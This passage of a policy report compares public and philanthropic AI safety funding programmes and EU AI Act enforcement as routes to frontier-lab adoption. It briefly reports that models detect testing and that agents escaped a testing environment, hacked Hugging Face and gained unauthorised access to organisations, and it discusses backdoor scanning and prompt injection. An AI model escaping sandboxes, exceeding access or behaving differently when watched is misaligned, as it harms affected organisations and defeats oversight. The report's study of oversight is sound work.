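AISI also uses tools built by labs. It used an early version of Anthropic's Petri in its own tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later built on Petri to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company. It wanted a more realistic setting because models often detect that they are being tested. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit founded by Inspect's creator, J.J. Allaire. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, AISI's red team now also works on Petri.

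Anthropic wanted Petri to be independent of any lab so that others would trust its results. In Anthropic's first trial, of 14 models in 111 situations, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. A competitor would trust that ranking more if someone outside Anthropic maintained the test. A university consortium could offer the same neutrality while its grant lasted, but AISI has permanent staff and has attracted more than 240 outside contributors to Inspect.

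### The Alignment Project

AISI also funds outside research through the Alignment Project, which it launched on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The project supports work on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the Canadian AI Safety Institute were among the first backers. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the fund grew to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

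Teams apply to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Alignment Project separately and don't need partners in other countries. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited the first application to 1,200 words on the problem, the plan and the budget. AISI planned to choose a shortlist within a week. Each shortlisted team would then spend four weeks improving its full proposal with an assigned researcher, and hear the result by 19 November, 70 days after the first deadline.

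AISI took longer than that, announcing the awards on 20 February 2026, according to a government release reproduced by Granted AI. The announcement came 163 days after the deadline, about a third less than the 245 days the European Commission allows for a Horizon Europe grant. The two periods aren't quite equivalent, because a given team may have signed its agreement before or after the announcement.

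More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied to the Alignment Project. AISI shortlisted 101, and 60 won. The success rate was about 7 per cent, less than half of Horizon Europe's. If a first application took three working days and a full proposal another 20, all the applicants together spent about 4,400 days, or roughly 140 for every million euros awarded. The Commission's estimate for applications to Horizon Europe works out at 98 to 145 days per million, so small grants with heavy competition may not save any labour overall. They do distribute it differently. Under these assumptions, nearly 90 per cent of the Alignment Project's applicants lost three days each, while an unsuccessful Horizon coordinator typically loses seven weeks or more.

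A team with a grant reports on milestones and is paid monthly in arrears. It must report more often than Horizon Europe requires, and a small non-profit may struggle to pay salaries while it waits for the money. But the team doesn't have to satisfy a coordinator or collect reports from partners. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, average about £450,000, and can include cloud computing and advice from AISI's researchers. They don't guarantee access to a lab's unreleased models.

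OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives its reasons. Labs are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but OpenAI sees no such advantage for them in much theoretical and exploratory work. It also wants outsiders to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. AISI was a convenient way to fund this research because it already had other funders, expert reviews and a queue of good proposals, so extra money could go straight to more projects.

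OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects are selected, but AISI's rules leave room for influence because they let each funder score applications by its own criteria. Some influence might help adoption, since a lab is more likely to read results it chose to pay for. But it would also make the research less independent, and OpenAI says independence is one of the things it is paying for.

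The projects are far removed from the tests labs run before releasing a model. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a training procedure whose outcome should be easier to predict. The Stanford project could eventually interest every lab, but no one will rely on a new training procedure until it works on very large models.

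There is no public evidence yet that a lab has used results from any of the 60 projects. This is unsurprising, because the awards were less than ten months old in early December 2026. It is more worrying that AISI promised a second round for summer 2026, then closed applications and said a similar programme was unlikely that year. It still expects to award other academic grants.

Some of the people who ran the fund have left, which shows that a small public team can lose much of its expertise at once. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and members of his alignment team joined researchers from the non-profit Timaeus to found Resolution, a research organisation that hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution has a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), several times the size of the whole Alignment Project. AISI hasn't publicly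 linked the departures to the missing second round.

Resolution's reasons for bringing researchers together also count against the fund its founders used to run. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months will manage very few exchanges before then. A large organisation can also afford the security that labs may demand before sharing their best models. Resolution still plans to give its research directors a lot of independence, because it thinks small teams succeed partly because coordinating takes them little effort. By contrast, a consortium of 26 organisations needs a lot of coordination, and its researchers work in different buildings.

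Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI shouldn't become a research funder, because its technical staff are scarce and other bodies can give out money. Their objection has some merit, since AISI's researchers spent weeks helping applicants when they could have been testing models. But expert help is also a large part of what distinguishes this fund from an ordinary grant scheme.

### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, gives each programme's director wide freedom to change the plan. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, about nine times ELSA's grant, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

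The first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that powerful AI could work under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only after checking a proof that its actions were safe. For an electricity grid, this could work as follows:

1. Engineers, helped by AI, write a mathematical model of the grid.
2. They write a specification, such as a maximum probability of a blackout.
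3. An AI system designs a controller for the grid, along with a certificate that the controller meets the specification.
4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, and the gatekeeper switches on the controller only if the certificate is valid.

A simple certificate shows why checking can be much easier than searching. Let x be the gap between the grid's frequency and its target, and suppose the controller halves this gap every second. Define

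V(x) = x²

After one second the gap is x/2, so V has fallen to

V(x/2) = x²/4 = V(x)/4

V shrinks to a quarter of its value each second, so the frequency must approach its target. One line of algebra proves this for every starting point, including those nobody would have tested. Mathematicians call V a Lyapunov function. For a real grid with thousands of variables, finding such a function is very hard, and the programme aims to use AI to search for one. But the guarantee applies only to the model, so it doesn't cover storms if the engineers left them out.

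Dalrymple's plan included £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Shortly before the final deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams. He expected many of the capabilities he had planned to fund to arrive anyway, because frontier models were improving so fast. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed in a single call, as Dalrymple recounts in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

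ARIA redirected nearly a third of the programme's budget after a few conversations, while ELSA kept all six of its original use cases after ChatGPT appeared. ARIA's quick decision hurt the teams that had prepared proposals for a competition with no winner, although ARIA had paid for the preparation. Relying so much on one person's judgement is also risky, but here the judgement looks sound because the £18 million would probably have bought abilities that the labs were about to sell cheaply.

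*Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, gives another reason for the change. Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, thought governments were now less likely to agree soon that powerful AI must run behind gatekeepers. The programme therefore put the £18 million into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs, and turned towards making society harder to attack. Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Teams build software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team tries to break it.

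This change makes the programme less relevant to the adoption test. The original gatekeeper would have controlled how labs' models operated, which is the fourth level of adoption. Proven software for a power station could prevent a great deal of harm from AI without any lab having to change its models.

Dalrymple still hopes that labs will use the tools, mainly as training material. A model could practise writing software with a proof, with the checker providing feedback on whether the proof was correct. The checker is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests, which cover only some cases. This training would teach models to write more reliable code, but it would also make them more capable, so it might not count as adopting a safety method. There is no public evidence that a frontier lab has used the tools in either way.

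### GARD

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the American military, ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). It dealt with inputs designed to fool a model, such as a sticker that makes an image classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. GARD is the closest match to ELSA among these programmes because such inputs were also one of ELSA's main subjects.

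DARPA signed contracts with several teams and could pay American technology companies directly. Intel led one four-year project with the Georgia Institute of Technology. Researchers from IBM, Google, the University of Chicago and two defence research organisations produced most of the public tools. Under Horizon Europe, the American companies could normally have taken part only as unpaid partners.

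DARPA's *GARD* lists four results that anyone can use:

- Armory runs repeatable tests of a defence against known attacks in realistic situations.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks, defences and measurements.
- APRICOT is a dataset for studying printed patches that fool programs which detect objects in photographs.
- Google's self-study collection contains examples of common kinds of defence on which researchers can practise.

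Armory uses the toolbox to run its attacks, so a researcher can compare a new defence with older ones without rewriting them all. DARPA deserves less credit for the toolbox than its list suggests, because IBM released a first version in 2018, before GARD's research began, and the programme paid for further development.

GARD had a user inside the government. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could adapt them for the rest of the armed forces, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). An official also said DARPA's teams had created new algorithms with researchers at Google. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

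Google's participation puts GARD at the second level of adoption, use in a lab's research. There is no public evidence that a frontier lab has used Armory or the toolbox to test a released chatbot. Both began with attacks on classifiers, and many of these techniques, like ELSA's certificates, don't transfer easily to chatbots. GARD's funding arrangement gave the research an official recipient, which ELSA lacked, but it didn't solve this transfer problem.

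### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and two connected philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, announced a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Open Philanthropy recommended a contribution of $5 million, which let the NSF fund more projects than its own share would have covered. The NSF ran the competition and distributed the money, so the philanthropies could use its review system.

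The NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered up to $800,000 for projects of up to three years and up to $1.5 million for projects of up to four. Only American universities and non-profits could apply, which excluded the labs, and the philanthropies' employees couldn't take part. The NSF planned to fund the first round before the fiscal year ended, about four months after the May deadline. For the January 2024 round, it had up to eight and a half months after the deadline.

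NSF announced 11 projects in the first round, worth $10.9 million in total. Five involved one university, five involved two and one involved three. These projects involve much less collaboration between institutions than a European network does, and research teams can choose to work this way when the funder doesn't require partners in several countries.

Most of the projects were about robots, vehicles, power systems or learning methods that such machines might use. Only two dealt mainly with generative AI. Researchers at Harvard planned to develop theoretical guarantees for systems like ChatGPT, and a team from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois planned to enforce safety rules on models that generate text or other sequences. The call also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so a proposal on jailbreaks or prompt injection would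 have been ineligible. Greshake and colleagues were showing at the time how serious prompt injection was.

The programme is now closed to applications, and there is no public evidence that a frontier lab has adopted a method from it. The NSF wanted general principles for designing safe systems, and a carmaker might benefit from those first, so the programme hasn't failed by its own aims. But it shows that a funder can keep teams small, involve a philanthropy concerned about advanced AI and still pay mostly for research that the labs don't need.

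### The arrangements side by side

In the table, "no evidence" means that there is no public evidence for that entry, so the true figure could be high or low.

| Arrangement | Start-up time | Overhead | Access to frontier models | Highest documented adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe consortia | 245 days from deadline to signature (target) | 9–12% of project cost for administration | Usually public products only | Level 1 (cited), for ELSA's prompt injection paper |
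| UK AI Security Institute | No call needed; Inspect came out 6 months after opening | No evidence | Some models before release, if labs agree | Level 3 (release tests), for Inspect through Petri |
| Alignment Project | 163 days from deadline to announcement | Monthly milestone reports; cost: no evidence | Computing and advice; unreleased models: no evidence | No evidence |
| Safeguarded AI | Applications reviewed quarterly; time to start: no evidence | Quarterly reports; cost: no evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
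| GARD | No evidence | No evidence | Google researchers took part; unreleased models: no evidence | Level 2 (research) |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 4 to 8.5 months from deadline to award (planned) | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

The overhead column has the weakest evidence. The European Commission has surveyed thousands of grant holders about administration, and none of the other funders has published a comparable figure. ARIA describes its quarterly reports as "light touch", but that is its own assessment rather than a measurement. Horizon Europe may look more bureaucratic than the others partly because the Commission has measured its overhead.

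Some of the newer programmes look worse than they are because they have had little time to produce work that labs could adopt. Direct preference optimization reached OpenAI's customers 19 months after publication, and sparse autoencoders took two years to reach a release test. At that pace, even an Alignment Project team that published on the day of its award wouldn't see a lab use its method until late 2027. GARD and the NSF's first projects have had more time, so the lack of evidence of adoption counts more against them.

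AISI's closeness to the labs probably explains much of its success. It employs people who used to work at labs, and the labs have political reasons to cooperate with a government that might regulate them. A university network with the same access might have done as well, and a government institute that no lab trusted would have many of a consortium's problems. Other European countries could copy AISI's structure quite easily, but they couldn't be sure of getting the same access.

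The programmes also address different problems. Inspect makes tests easier to run, which is useful to a lab whatever it wants to test. The Alignment Project funds theory that may not matter for years, and Safeguarded AI now concentrates on other people's software. Inspect is also hard to compare with ELSA because it is the best-known product of a whole institute, while ELSA is judged on all its papers. GARD is the fairest comparison, and it does only slightly better than ELSA. The main difference is that Google took part in GARD.

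There are too few programmes to separate the effect of the funding arrangement from the effects of subject, age and access. The Commission could learn more from its own calls by splitting the money for one topic equally between consortia and teams of one to three organisations, giving both the same access to computing, and comparing how many outsiders use their methods.

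## Adoption required by law

A frontier lab may also use a safety method because a law or a regulator requires it. Researchers who seek such a requirement have to convince officials and the experts who advise them, but they don't need access to the lab's models or a contact inside the company. The resulting rule has to be specific enough to change what the lab does.

Tripwire, the hypothetical backdoor scanner from three universities, could reach a lab this way in five steps:

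1. The universities publish Tripwire, with evidence that it finds hidden triggers.
2. Experts working for the European Commission or a standards body compare such scanners and recommend that developers use one.
3. The drafters of a code of practice turn this advice into a measure, such as checking for hidden triggers before release.
4. A law makes developers responsible for the risk, and a developer can follow the code to show that it complies.
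5. The lab scans its next model and reports the result to the regulator.

The advice tends to become more general as it is turned into law. A recommendation to use Tripwire may become a rule to test for backdoors, and then a duty to use "state-of-the-art" tests. A lab can then comply by using its own scanner. If it does, the universities have changed the lab's behaviour, but the lab hasn't adopted their tool.

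### What the AI Act and its code require

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Today's frontier models are well above it.

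Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, including by attacking them; assess and reduce systemic risks; record and report serious incidents; and keep the models secure. It doesn't specify which tests to run. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) provides that detail. Nine independent experts led its safety chapter.

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. According to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, the company must always assess four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company also writes a framework that describes its tests, its limits on risk and who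 is responsible for what. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before release, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and review it at least once a year.

Signatories must also try hard to bring out what a model can do. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists extra computing time, tools and additional training among the ways to do this. A model that fails a dangerous task after one simple prompt may succeed with this help.

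Independent outsiders must normally test the model too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives two exceptions: the company can show that the model is about as safe as one already shown to be safe, or it can't find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable search. Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its full written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Universities can usually get this access only by private agreement. The second exception suggests a useful job for a consortium, because a lab could hardly claim it if a qualified group with secure facilities was available.

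The chapter describes kinds of method and leaves the developer to choose the tools. It doesn't require AgentDojo, Inspect or any test from ELSA, TAILOR or HumanE-AI-Net. Its list of possible safeguards does include techniques that give strong quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, which would cover certificates like those from ELSA's members if anyone could make them work for a chatbot. But this is poor evidence of ELSA's influence, because the wording closely resembles that of a 2024 paper on "guaranteed safe" AI by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others, and Bengio helped to lead the drafting of the code. Labs are also free to use other safeguards.

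### Who has signed and what changed in July 2026

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral as signatories to the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one relevant here. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign, and TechInformed found no Chinese company on the early list.

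Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds everyone who offers such a model in the EU, so Meta has to show compliance another way. Under the code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore slightly overstates the reward for signing when it describes a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the code obeys the law. Signatories do save paperwork, and Bertuzzi reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

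The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act still covers developers based outside the EU. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned, but the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A consortium whose methods suit hospitals or carmakers may therefore wait longer for the law to create demand than one whose methods suit frontier models.

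### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office starts with informal technical discussions, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". If these aren't enough, it can demand information, require access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

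Rules adopted in July give the European Commission a much stronger power of access than an outside researcher normally has. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to cover the weights, the source code and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can make the company switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. In an emergency, it can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the company appears to have broken the law. The UK institute, by comparison, depends on the labs' consent.

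The AI Office may test a model when a company's answers leave its compliance unclear, or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists an alert from the Scientific Panel as one reason for an investigation. The panel has 60 independent experts, most of them at universities, so academics have a formal way to prompt a test of a frontier model.

Academics can also carry out the tests, since the Commission may appoint outside experts. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the company, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. This rule protects the independence of the results, but it also means that a university that has just spent a year on a joint project with Anthropic would be a weak candidate to evaluate Claude for the AI Office. Consortia therefore face a trade-off, because close work with a lab makes voluntary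 adoption more likely.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered security, outside evaluators' access and how companies monitor the use of their models. Officials also asked how the labs act on safety recommendations from outside, which is close to asking whether they adopt other people's work.

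OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after two incidents in the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts a lab's own testing beyond the AI Office's powers. The code covers development as well as release, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office will find it harder to require better sandboxes or monitoring at the stage when both incidents happened.

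There is no public evidence so far that the AI Office has fined a frontier lab or forced one to open a model for testing. Its capacity is also limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, about a third of the UK institute's technical staff.

### ELSA's advice on the rules

ELSA made its clearest contribution to Article 50, which requires developers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Angelov describes the work as an independent expert study on technical means "towards the code of practice", which places it at the second of the five steps. The EU then produced a separate code on marking, and more than 180 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. The marking requirement applied to new systems from 2 August and to older ones from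 2 December.

Marking is harder than it sounds, especially for text. One published method uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary into two random halves, "green" and "red", and makes the model slightly prefer green words. A detector that knows the rule counts the green words, g, among n words and calculates

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Ordinary writing should contain about as many green words as red ones, so z should be close to zero. If 130 of 200 words are green, z is about 4.2, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 times. But rewriting the text with another model can remove most of the signal, and a short message has too few words for a reliable result. An expert study is useful because officials need to know what they can realistically require by law.

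According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, OpenAI signed the code on marking and uses two systems: C2PA, which attaches a signed record of a file's origin, and SynthID, which hides a pattern in the content itself. OpenAI plans to extend marking to text. A group of technology and media companies developed C2PA, and Google DeepMind developed SynthID. OpenAI began adding C2PA records to images in 2024, more than two years before the duty applied.

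ELSA may therefore have helped officials write the rule, but companies supplied the methods that OpenAI uses to comply with it. No public evidence shows which parts of the code, if any, came from ELSA's study. Other experts advised on the same questions, so the rule might have been much the same without ELSA.

ELSA's influence on the safety chapter is even harder to trace. Its experts joined a panel on loss of control at an AI Office workshop on best practices for evaluating systemic risk, and at another workshop they spoke about what developers had and hadn't learned from cybersecurity. Loss of control is now one of the four compulsory risks, but many researchers outside ELSA had argued for including it. Workshops like these probably help officials most by showing them which tests are ready to use and whom to ask for advice.

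### Contracts instead of grants

The AI Office also buys research directly. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported that the Commission invited bids in May 2025 for technical help worth €9 million. The work is divided into six lots, five covering different kinds of risk and one for software to test agents, according to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. The average lot is worth €1.5 million, about a fifth of ELSA's grant.

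In November 2026, the AI Office chose a consortium of Capgemini, Wavestone and the French testing laboratory LNE to cover cyber risks. Woollacott writes that the consortium is concerned with models that find software flaws, write programs to exploit them or coordinate large attacks. The partners will model these risks and design ways to check whether companies comply. They also aim to standardise how evaluators measure a model's hacking ability, which could eventually give labs and regulators comparable results.

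Another lot covers CBRN weapons. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announces a three-year project led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. Its partners are SecureBio, which ran the virology test on GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, and SaferAI, which worked with ELSA on cyberattacks. Three subcontractors add expertise in threats and in building tests. SecureBio can now influence labs both by running tests they want and by helping the regulator test them. FAR.AI will also do red teaming for the lot on harmful manipulation.

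Both groups are consortia, but they are far smaller than ELSA and have a customer from the first day. The table compares their contracts with an ordinary research grant.

| | Horizon Europe grant | AI Office contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task | Applicants, within a published topic | The AI Office, with details agreed during the work |
| Who owns the result | The partners | Normally the EU |
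| First user | Often unknown at the start | The AI Office |
| Wait after the deadline | 245 days to signature (target) | 161 days to the announcement for CBRN risks |

The contracts don't always start sooner. Bids were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. If the cyber contract came from the same round of bids, it was announced 442 days after that deadline. The advantage comes once the work is under way, because a contractor can hand over a test as soon as it works and the AI Office can use it on the next model, whereas ELSA's researchers had to find their own users.

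Ownership also has a drawback. The European Commission says some of the tools its contractors develop will be "private to the Commission". Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, but it also stops labs from running the tests before releasing a model. A regulator's private test therefore doesn't count as adoption at any of the four levels unless the lab changes something in response. A public grant is better for the research community because other groups can inspect and improve the work it funds.

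### Weak tests, paper compliance and general wording

A law can keep a weak test in use for years. If the EU had made AgentDojo's original attack compulsory in 2024, labs could now pass with models that are still vulnerable to newer attacks in the same simulated settings. The code reduces this danger by requiring a framework that is at least state of the art and letting companies use a better method. The yearly review also helps, provided somebody tracks new attacks. FAR.AI's contract includes regular briefings on new models, incidents and testing techniques, which is a good use of a small part of the budget. If the AI Office wants to name a specific test, it could approve that test for one year and require new evidence before renewing the approval.

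A more serious worry is that companies will comply only on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, mostly drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent. Many companies promised only to "consider" important steps or to take them "as appropriate", so an outsider couldn't tell whether they had kept their word. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which suggests that much of the weakness was avoidable.

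These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which has its own proposals for how companies should manage risk, and different criteria could have produced higher scores. Still, a lab could easily write a good document without changing its tests. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample text that a lab could fill in, based mainly on the EU code, though METR warns that using it may not be enough to comply.

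The AI Office no longer has to rely on documents. It rejected the first submissions from OpenAI and Anthropic as insufficient, and it can now demand the model itself and have independent experts test it. With 36 evaluators and a few contractors, the Office can't check every claim. But only a handful of companies make the most capable models, so even two or three thorough inspections a year could make false claims risky, though the Office hasn't yet shown that it will carry them out.

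When a law is worded generally, labs choose the method, which limits what a consortium can gain from the law. A lab can meet a requirement to use state-of-the-art tests by using its own, and because labs developed many of the best-known methods, they have a head start in defining the state of the art. Some of this freedom is sensible, because officials know less than the labs about what works on a new model, and a rule that named one tool would protect its makers from competition.

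Officials can make general wording more precise later. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) does this for a commitment on how companies divide responsibility for risk. It interprets the text, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist. A similar guide to backdoor tests could set a minimum detection rate and cite Tripwire as one tool that meets it. Officials could also raise such points with all the code's signatories at once through their joint taskforce, which the AI Office chairs.

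To benefit, a consortium would need a finished tool and convincing comparisons by the time the experts start writing, which is hard to arrange on a four-year plan. Evidence from frontier models, not just small open ones, would also help. The AI Office could provide this by having independent experts run Tripwire and a lab's own scanner on the same model. If Tripwire found triggers that the lab's scanner missed, the lab would struggle to argue that its own method was the state of the art.
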